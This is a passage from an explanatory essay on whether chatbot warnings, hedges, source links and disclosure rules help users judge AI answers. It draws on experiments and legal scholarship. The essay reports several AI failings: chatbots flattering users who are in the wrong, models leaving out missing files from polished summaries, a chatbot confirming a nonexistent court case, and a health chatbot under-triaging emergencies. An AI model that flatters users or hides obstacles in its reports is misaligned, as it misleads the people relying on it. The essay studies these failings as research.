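A company could instead warn about a particular failing. Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people about sycophancy protects them. The final sample was 2,610 people who had been in an ambiguous dispute, such as one over leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable. Each person sent a chatbot eight messages about their dispute. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

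The groups differed only in the banner displayed above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner. Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which is similar to the notices that disclosure laws now require. A third group was told that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

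The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome the researchers measured. The table compares the two flattery warnings with no banner. It gives each effect size (d), which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets. A d of about 0.2 is small.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
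|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the dispute | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Only the results in the first four rows are statistically significant. People who saw the warnings trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were not clearly less sure that they had behaved well, and they were no more inclined to apologise or make amends.

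The title draws a sharper contrast between perceptions and influence than the data support. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered, and planned to conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings extend to 0.19 and 0.20 in the helpful direction, so the experiment could not rule out a meaningful benefit. The estimated effects, −0.08 and −0.09, are also not much smaller than the −0.11 for trust in the chatbot's performance, which counted as a change. The warnings may have had a small effect on how people judged themselves. The evidence on repairing the dispute is closer to showing no benefit, at least for the longer warning.

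All four groups talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much harm the flattery did or what share of that harm a warning removed. Earlier experiments, some by members of the same team, compared flattering chatbots with ones that did not flatter and found that flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts. The experiment with warnings also measured intentions to apologise, which people may not act on.

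Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings didn't do more, one of which is that flattery may work through feelings. Participants felt just as understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot when a banner had warned them, and earlier research on people found that flattery can influence us even when we know it is insincere. A woman who left an old friend off a guest list might read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still finish the conversation feeling better about the list.

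Another possibility is that people think such warnings apply to somebody else, as participants did in a separate experiment on health risks by Zhou and colleagues. One participant wrote that they worried about others but that the risks were not of great concern "to me personally".

### Cards about health risks

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four groups first went through a series of cards about the risks of LLMs. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and showed an example health conversation with the reason the chatbot's reply might be inappropriate. Participants rated how important each risk was and said whether they had already known about it.

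Two of these four groups read about general risks of LLMs, and two read about risks specific to health. In each pair, one group also read cards explaining how LLMs work, for instance that they produce text by probability and that users often can't trace an answer's source. All 500 people then clicked through the same five scripted health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2, and filled in questionnaires.

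Average trust in LLMs for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the generic line (d = −0.45). This medium-sized effect was two to four times as large as the effects of the flattery warnings. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26), although all the cards used health conversations as examples. The cards on how LLMs work may have lowered trust a little further, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.071).

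Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM. Confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 compared with 3.97), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants said that people should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

The effect also depended on the task. Participants said how comfortable they would feel using an LLM and using an ordinary search engine for five kinds of task. The cards moved people towards search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition or impairment (d = −0.30). They had little effect on preferences for lifestyle advice or emotional companionship, and people in every group preferred the LLM for companionship.

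Among participants who saw only the generic line, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and felt most certain about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among the least informed participants, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. The cards raised confidence only among people who already knew more about LLMs, and lowered it among people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

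These differences are less certain than the overall fall in trust. The researchers measured AI literacy with just two questions, and their tests of these patterns were exploratory. They report ten such tests in one place and 15 in another. The link between AI literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for either number of tests, but the link between AI literacy and trust (p = 0.033) would not. Lower confidence may also not be a bad result, because someone who knows very little about LLMs but is sure about when to use them probably should be less sure.

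Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of notice, so it can't show whether the generic line has any effect. It also measured only attitudes, and nobody had to accept or reject an answer. The trust score covers several attitudes, including people's willingness to give a chatbot their address and phone number. A person could become more careful about privacy without getting better at noticing a wrong dose. Participants answered the questionnaires within minutes of reading the cards, so the effect may fade, as patients' knowledge often does.

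### What lower trust does to 100 answers

Lower trust isn't always an improvement. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 100 questions and gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. She can't tell which are which, and she follows 90% of each kind, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. After the company adds a warning, she follows only 70% of each kind, or 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. She now follows 4 fewer wrong answers, but also 16 fewer right ones.

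A different warning could also make her stop following 20 answers, but mostly wrong ones, say 12 wrong and 8 right. In the table, a good decision means following a right answer or not following a wrong one.

| | Right answers followed, of 80 | Wrong answers followed, of 20 | Good decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Warning that lowers trust in every answer | 56 | 14 | 62 |
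| Warning that mostly affects wrong answers | 64 | 6 | 78 |

She follows 70 answers with either warning, and she might well give the same rating on a trust questionnaire. But her decisions get worse with one warning and better with the other. Researchers therefore need to know which answers were right, and to count separately how often people follow wrong answers and reject right ones. Neither the flattery experiment nor the risk-card experiment did this.

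Whether it is worth losing 16 right answers to avoid 4 errors depends on what the answers are about. If a warning lowers trust in every answer equally, the number of right answers lost for each error avoided is

accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy) = 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4

Losing four right answers to prevent one error is a bad trade for recipes, but an error in a drug dose could easily do more harm than that loss. The ratio also gets worse as chatbots become more accurate. At 95% accuracy, users lose 19 right answers for each error the same kind of warning prevents.

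Blanket caution makes sense for the hospital's hip-patient chatbot, as long as it covers only one kind of answer. When the chatbot advises a patient with a sore calf to wait, it is wrong 1 time in 4. If every such patient ignores the advice and rings the ward, the nurses take three unnecessary calls for each urgent case they catch. Most hospitals would gladly accept that. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues also find more promise in this sort of information. In one study they cover, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task.

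The calculation also depends on people doing nothing else when they stop following an answer. If the woman asks a pharmacist or checks a good website about the 20 answers she no longer trusts, she may recover most of the 16 right ones and lose only some time. A warning that lowers trust does much less damage if it also leads people to check answers, but experiments on general warnings have mostly not measured checking.

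### Notices with unintended effects

In one experiment, labeling posts as AI-generated made people believe accurate posts less and false posts more. For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. Four posts were meant to be accurate and four to repeat popular myths. A random selection carried a red label saying the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility on a five-point scale.

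The label lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points and raised the credibility of the false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims seem more believable, but also as cold, which makes a good explanation less convincing. Most earlier studies of AI labels found that the labels lower people's opinion of a text, but many of those studies did not compare true texts with false ones.

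A simpler possible explanation is that the label only made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in a trial run found fairly credible and false posts that they found fairly unconvincing. Less confident readers would rate both sets closer to the middle of the scale, so the true posts would lose credibility and the false ones would gain it. On either explanation, the label made true and false posts harder to tell apart. For the woman with 100 answers, that would be worse than a warning that lowers trust in everything equally.

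Lin and Zhang collected their data in spring 2024 and used only eight posts, so the study needs repeating with more material and in other countries. Unlike a chatbot's warning, the label identified the author and did not mention mistakes. But it closely resembles the labels that several governments now require on AI-generated content, and people hope those labels will encourage readers to be critical.

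Some users may take a warning as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with and without disclaimers. One participant commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This reasoning is sensible for a human adviser, because one who admits to gaps in their knowledge is often more reliable than one who never does. But a fixed disclaimer appears under every answer, so it doesn't indicate that the chatbot has detected a gap in a particular one. The evidence that many users think this way is very weak, because it comes from open-ended comments rather than a measured rise in trust.

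In the same study, Todkar asked participants to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was a disclaimer, depending on its position and style, and 3.12 when there was none. People reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer they had not seen, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether warnings affect them.

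*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that notices identifying a chatbot as AI may increase users' trust. It also argues, convincingly, that such notices would hardly protect some users of Replika, an app that describes itself as an "AI friend", because they already know the chatbot is not human and still consider it a friend. Its claim about trust has less support, since the AI-only banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not measurably change trust. However, their participants had only one conversation, and people may use a companion app for years.

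### Accuracy labels on competing systems

A disclosure can also help people choose between AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small market of simulated AI systems, some of them bad. The 330 participants each faced 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants earned money for each correct decision and found out straight away whether they had been right.

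Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label for each system. The labels helped because a low figure always meant that the system was bad. They could also mislead, because a third of the bad systems had high figures, like products that do well in benchmark tests but badly in real use.

The labels changed which AI systems people used, but not how often they used AI. Participants with labels chose bad systems much less often, which led to about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten when three of the ten systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, most of the systems with a high figure were bad too, and the labels made no significant difference to the number of correct decisions. Without labels, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected this.

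A final group of 30 people also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify good systems with certainty. Only one of the ten systems was good, and these participants almost always avoided the other nine. Yet they handed over just 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time and people working alone typically manage 50% to 60% on such tasks. They made about five fewer correct decisions out of 30 than they would have by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. The group was small, but its results show that people can know which system is better and still use it too little.

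The labels were useful because they differed between systems. If all ten systems had carried the line "AI can make mistakes", nobody could have used it to choose between them. Participants also had training that most chatbot users lack. They completed a tutorial on what accuracy and data quality meant, and had to answer every question about it correctly to continue. The experiment therefore shows only how people use labels they understand.

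Someone with a single chatbot can't compare ten systems, but they usually have some alternative to it. The hip patients can ring the ward, and a facts box covering both the chatbot and the nurses would let them compare the two much as they would compare several systems. Some would probably still rely on their own judgement and not ring anyone.

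## Marking uncertain answers and getting users to check them

A mark on the answer itself could help the man with the blood pressure tablets tell a good answer about ibuprofen from a bad one, which a general warning cannot do. The mark might be a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a highlight on a doubtful word, a confidence percentage, a link to a source, or a statement that the system often gets drug interactions wrong.

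Marking uncertain answers helps only if most of the marked answers are wrong and users who see a mark act on it, for example by looking the answer up.

### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, while a fourth had no AI. The researchers took the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. The first group saw plain answers. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

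| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People without AI did best because most of the others went along with an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw answers without hedges were right 33.0% of the time, while people with no AI were right 64.7% of the time. People who saw first-person hedges were right on a little under half of these questions, so the hedges reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

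In Kim and colleagues' study, only first-person hedges produced results significantly different from those of plain answers. But first-person and impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects is less firmly supported than it sounds.

Impersonal and first-person hedges may also work differently. In the group with impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of the answers without a hedge and 70.9% of those with one. With first-person hedges, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and could be due to chance. But people in that group seemed warier of wrong answers without a hedge. They answered 43.6% of those questions correctly, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group with plain answers. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may therefore have worked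 partly as a warning about the whole system.

Hedges prompted some checking too. People reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of the other answers in the same group. People with no AI did a search for 92.9% of the questions. None of the participants were asking about their own symptoms. Someone asking about their own sore calf might search more, or might prefer to believe the comforting answer.

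### Putting the doubt in the right place

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. Their estimates for hedged and unhedged answers, both right and wrong, make it possible to calculate roughly how often people would have been correct if the hedges had been placed differently.

| Where the hedges fall | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
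|---|---|---|
| Only on right answers | 66% | 58% |
| At random | 69% | 65% |
| Only on wrong answers | 72% | 71% |

Changing only where the impersonal phrase appears could therefore change accuracy by 13 percentage points. Even perfectly placed hedges would leave accuracy slightly below the 74% achieved by people who had no AI. These estimates assume that people would react to each hedge as they did in the experiment. If hedges were reliable, people would probably learn to take them more seriously, so the real benefit could be larger.

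No model can hedge all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs often hedged, but the hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Newer models' internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance but far from perfectly. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched that confidence.

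Rare errors make the problem harder. The hospital's chatbot advised hip patients to wait 9,020 times and was wrong 20 times. Suppose its designers added a mark of doubt that appeared on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and on only 5% of the 9,000 right ones, or 450. That would be a better signal than most models can give. But

share of marked "wait" answers that were wrong = 15 ÷ (15 + 450) ≈ 1 in 31

A patient who called the ward every time he saw the mark would nearly always hear that he hadn't needed to call. After a few such calls, he might well start to ignore the mark, a reaction researchers call alarm fatigue.

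Some limits should be easier to report than doubt about a fact. For example, an AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, may find that a file it needs is missing. If a user asks for a summary of last year's complaints and gets a fluent one, they have no reason to suspect that the March file was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company's new models more often failed to mention such obstacles in two tests. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

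That result suggests the models could report the obstacles but often didn't unless instructed to. What users learn therefore depends on how each company sets up its product. A company that builds an app on the same models without similar instructions may get polished work with no sign that part of the material was missing. Newer models are evidently not always better at this than older ones.

### Highlighted words and indirect answers

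*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared the disclaimer that helped people with logic questions to two more elaborate methods. One highlighted words the LLM had assigned a low probability, in pink below about 61% and in a stronger red below about 37%. The other gave an argument but not the answer it supported, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

Participants first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. They counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees with the advice doesn't have to decide whether to follow it. The table gives the results for the logic questions. The last column shows how often people would have decided well if GPT-4o had been right in 80% of these disagreements.

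| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 62% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 68% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 54% |
| No stated answer | 58% | 63% | 59% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often, though these drops were small enough to be due to chance. If the drops are real, both methods would make decisions worse with a chatbot that is usually right. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of well-placed to misplaced reliance (p = 0.04), but the researchers did not correct for making 36 comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

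The wording and position of this disclaimer may have helped. It was written in the first person and came at the end of the advice itself. It asked people to verify the information and, unlike ChatGPT's grey line, included a reason: "I may not have complete information about your context".

Participants also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars, and none of the methods improved appropriate reliance on that task. With highlighting, the share who almost completely adopted good advice fell from 47% to 30%. When the advice left out the final calculation, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt, and were less likely to use good advice at all.

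Highlighting probably failed in part because it marked uncertainty about wording rather than facts. An LLM may give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well. For example, it might give "roughly" and "about" similar probabilities but give the number that follows a high one, and the reader would see "roughly" in red even though nothing was wrong. The researchers did not tell participants how they had chosen the words to highlight. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

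A single percentage for the whole answer avoids that confusion. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified the sentiment of texts and answered questions better when they saw the system's numerical confidence. Kim and colleagues tested words instead because people, including experts, often misread numbers and charts that show uncertainty. A percentage also has to be accurate, because a chatbot that displays "90% sure" on answers that are right 60% of the time would do more harm than one that displays nothing.

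### Links to sources

A source link gives people something outside the answer to compare it with. An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source links were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Users don't always open the sources an AI links to. Kim and colleagues' participants reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some apparently relied on the titles. One wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it.

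Many answers mention evidence without linking to any. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. Among 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and received a relevant reply, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority. Only 1.33% contained a web address.

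That gap is probably overstated. In a small check, about a third of the answers that the researchers' software had flagged as appealing to an authority did not really do so. The saved records also lack some sources that users may have seen on the screen. But these errors would have to be very large to close the gap. A hip patient who reads that "studies show mild swelling is normal" is reassured but isn't told which studies to look up.

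### Describing where a system fails

A designer who knows where a system tends to fail can put that information next to the affected answers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people and three older kinds of AI system, which detected fake reviews, classified satellite images and identified birds. Each person classified 30 items. One group had no AI. A second group saw an AI's suggestions and was told that it was 90% accurate overall. A third group saw the same information, plus a short description on 10 items giving the AI's accuracy for that type of item. These 10 came from two types on which the AI did much worse than usual.

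The descriptions helped people correct more of the AI's errors on the items that had a description, and people tended to follow the AI more on the items that didn't. A general warning could hardly have the second effect, since it gives people no reason to trust any answer more. Ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and helpfulness did not change significantly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the improvement.

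The benefits varied between tasks. A description added little when the AI's mistake was already obvious, and it could not help people who recognised a mistake but were unable to correct it. Each task had only 25 people per group, and Cabrera and colleagues did not test chatbots, which answer a much wider range of questions.

Their advice for writing descriptions would suit a hospital. A description should give people something to do, be short enough to remember, and cover only failures that are common or serious. The warning about calf pain meets all three conditions, and it would work much better than the mark of doubt in the earlier calculation. If every patient who saw the mark rang the ward, the nurses would take 465 calls and catch 15 of the 20 errors. If every patient with a sore or swollen calf ignored the advice to wait and rang instead, the nurses would take 56 calls and catch 14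 errors.

The description does so much better because most of the invented hospital's errors concern one symptom. If a system's errors were scattered over hundreds of subjects, no short description could cover them, and marking individual answers might be the only option.

People's greater trust in the remaining answers could also be dangerous. That trust helped Cabrera and colleagues' participants because the AI was more accurate on the items without a description. At the hospital, it could make patients too ready to believe the chatbot about a leaking wound.

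### Whether people check at all

Most of these experiments showed people marks designed to make them careful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied what people do with confident answers when checking is easy. Each of 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could click a button to search the web for the question, and could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's own accounts.

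People still depended heavily on the chatbot. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. If everyone had checked its answers thoroughly and successfully, those odds would have been the same in both cases.

Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to send the same chatbot another message. Whether people checked depended very little on the question, and they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

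Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the user, but their design made any other finding unlikely. The chatbot's right and wrong answers had the same style and a similar structure, with no hedges, so nothing in an answer indicated that it needed checking. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a hedge can make the same person check some answers more than others. It is unknown whether a hedge would prompt the 63 people who never looked to check an answer.

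Visiting ordinary websites did not make people measurably more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. For each question, the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. For example, when asked which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which has more than any country but is a French territory. Someone who looks up ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets on a good medical website should be more likely to find the right answer.

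People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. Their evidence doesn't show that this works, because a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more. People who use several tools may simply be better at such questions. Those who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found.

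Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version, but their accuracy was not significantly lower.

These participants may have checked more than most users do. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer and knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

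Biswas and Lin's records come from people who were not taking part in an experiment. Of users' replies to answers that could be checked, 28.7% either asked for evidence or confirmation, which the researchers call checking, or disputed the answer. The rest continued without expressing doubt. An LLM sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its checking labels and 92% of its dispute labels.

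That figure is not the share of answers people check, because the records leave out anyone who read an answer and closed the window. The records also can't show whether a user opened another website or asked a pharmacist, and they count "Are you sure?" as checking, although it only produces another answer from the same system.

Users checked answers slightly more often when the wording was uncertain. The ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was 10% higher after such answers, so if 100 users normally checked for every 600 who accepted, about 110 would check after uncertain wording. The wording may not have caused this, since chatbots probably hedge more on questions that already make people doubtful. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users who saw uncertain wording checked somewhat more and disputed somewhat less. A programmer can often check an uncertain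 answer by running the code, but a hip patient has no similar way to test his own calf.

Users expressed far more doubt in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or disputed in more than 70% of those replies. Differences between conversations accounted for about a fifth of the total variation. People's habits seem to matter in real use, but less than in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where everyone answered the same kind of trivia and only a few pence were at stake.

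### What a doctor can add to "I'm not sure"

A doctor examining a swollen calf might say that it is probably a strain, but that she can't rule out a clot without a scan and wants one done today. The patient hears what she is unsure about, why, and what would settle it, when he has to decide what to do. He can ask what worries her, and he may mention that he spent six hours in a car on Sunday, which could change her assessment.

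Kim and colleagues' participants could not ask the search engine why it hedged, so they had to guess. Of the 186 people in the two groups with hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedge was there to make the system seem more human or to avoid liability, and someone who takes a hedge for legal caution has little reason to check the answer.

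Users of a real chatbot can ask why it is unsure, but the reply comes from the same model that produced the doubtful answer. That reply can be unreliable, as when ChatGPT confirmed a court case that did not exist. The doctor can press on the calf, read the patient's record or telephone a colleague, so her second answer can draw on more evidence than her first. A chatbot with web search can also find new material, but Yazan and colleagues' chatbot had web search and still produced the wrong answers used in their study.

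Many doctors seem to fall short of this, judging by the Israeli patients who remembered no discussion of alternatives. But a doctor who is unsure can order the scan herself, while a chatbot that prints "I'm not sure" leaves the patient to find out. Its designers could make that easier by having it name the missing information and someone who can get it. For example, "I can't tell a strain from a clot without an examination, so ring the ward now" explains the doubt and directs the patient to a nurse who can ask about his leg.

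## Deciding when disclosure is not enough

Every disclosure depends on the recipient doing something. When a chatbot tells a hip patient to ring the ward, for example, he still has to make the call. Two American legal scholars think lawmakers should mostly stop relying on disclosure.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that required disclosures. Lenders, pawnshops, dog breeders and doctors must all make them. They accept that information sometimes helps people decide, but they object to laws that make an expert give a novice a standard package of facts and expect the novice to choose well. They argue that this method needs an impossibly long series of successes. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, the expert has to present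 them clearly, and the novice has to read them, understand them and work out what they mean for the choice.

Most reformers try to shorten or simplify the disclosure. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider's summary of a later book in The Regulatory Review, distinguishes the overload within one disclosure from the accumulation of many. A US agency designed simpler mortgage forms that did well in experiments, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a loan, often more than a hundred pages. No single agency has the power to reduce the total. The disclosure under a chatbot likewise competes for attention with cookie banners, privacy policies and terms of service.

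Disclosure also has drawbacks. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up its programme for the Patient Self-Determination Act. Required notices leave staff less time to teach patients to take their medicines. Written information benefits well-educated people most. Lawmakers who have required a notice may also feel they have dealt with the problem.

A disclosure can weaken other protections. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, often in part because the company hid it. A company that disclosed the term in the approved way can argue that it hid nothing, even if no customer read the disclosure.

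Medical research supports much of this argument, but not the claim that disclosure is bound to fail. Clearer medicine labels improved understanding, and the bowel screening aid changed what people did. The point about disclosures accumulating is harder to answer, because researchers usually test a label or leaflet by itself. A hospital that tests its warning on 120 patients in a quiet room could repeat the mortgage agency's experience.

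### Replies to the critique

Some disclosures are simple and arrive at the right time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves cite the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants display in their windows. The grades seem to have influenced customers and made restaurants cleaner. A diner sees one letter while choosing where to eat and may decide on that alone. A single grade for a general chatbot would be less useful, because the chatbot could be excellent on recipes and poor on drug interactions.

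Disclosure may also work without teaching people anything. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015) describes a study in which posting calorie counts at Starbucks cut the average calories per purchase by 6%. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not significantly improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their purchases. The counts probably worked as a reminder. The study is better evidence of information changing behaviour without being learned than the photocopier experiment is, because it concerns real purchases.

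Bubb also shows the limits of such influence. In a US survey, 41.5% of smokers underestimated how many smokers die of smoking-related illness. The rest were right or already guessed too high, so a frightening picture that raised everyone's estimate would make most smokers' beliefs less accurate. Bubb thinks such pictures may still be justified for cigarettes, because regulators want nearly everybody to smoke less. One study estimated that Canada's graphic warnings cut the smoking rate by 12% to 20%. Chatbot users need to reject wrong answers and keep following right ones, so a warning that lowers their trust in every answer suits them less well.

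A disclosure can also change the company that makes it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman found in *Disclosure* (2014) that providers often respond to disclosure more than recipients do. The US rule that employers must tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to affect employers' decisions more than workers', and it has more effect where a union can interpret the information. The legal scholar Eric Orts argues in *Defending Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review) that having to report can make a company examine its own performance, and cites energy labels and greenhouse gas reporting.

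Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reply that good intermediaries don't need disclosure laws is unconvincing for AI. A journalist can put test questions to a hospital's chatbot, but only the hospital and its supplier can count the clots it missed in real conversations, so a watchdog depends on them to publish the figures. A vague notice gives a watchdog no useful information, and a company that has printed one may feel less need to fix the fault. Loewenstein and colleagues warn of a similar effect in advisers, who may feel free to pursue their own interests once they have disclosed a conflict of interest.

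The right to know doesn't depend on any of these effects. Israel's Supreme Court relied on a similar idea when it treated interference with a patient's autonomy as a harm in itself. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that giving people more information doesn't make them autonomous. They are right about contracts nobody can read, but their argument doesn't justify hiding a known fault from someone who wants to hear about it. A company can owe its users both an honest account of what goes wrong and protection that works even if they ignore that account.

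### What protects patients who understand nothing

The man with the blood pressure tablets would have had several protections even if he had thrown the leaflet away. Before he took the first tablet, a regulator had reviewed evidence that the drug was safe and effective, and a licensing body had checked his doctor's qualifications. The pharmacy could not legally supply the tablets without a prescription, and the pharmacist could check them against his other medicines. If carelessness by one of these professionals injured him, he could sue.

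Shops sell low-dose ibuprofen without a prescription, so its safety depends much more on the information on the box. But regulators allow this only for drugs they think people can use safely without a doctor. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter often has to test whether ordinary people understand the label and can tell whether the drug suits them. So in medicine, information becomes the main safeguard only after someone has judged that it will be enough.

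General chatbots have few equivalents, as the table shows.

| Protection | In medicine | For a general chatbot at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A board checks doctors' qualifications and can stop them practising | No equivalent |
| Approval before sale | A regulator reviews trials of each new drug | Usually none, though regulators review some AI sold as a medical device, and EU rules for most high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
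| Prescription rules | Patients can get some drugs only through a qualified professional | The company mostly decides which questions its chatbot refuses |
| Liability | Patients can sue over negligent care or defective products | Possible, but courts have decided few cases |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a later test in which researchers gave the chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, including in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill.

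According to Advisory Board (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that people don't typically use the product this way and that it is designed for follow-up questions. The objection may be fair, but only a trial with real users could settle it. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, wants companies to run controlled trials before they release anything that makes such decisions, as regulators already expect for drugs.

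### When a good model doesn't help its users

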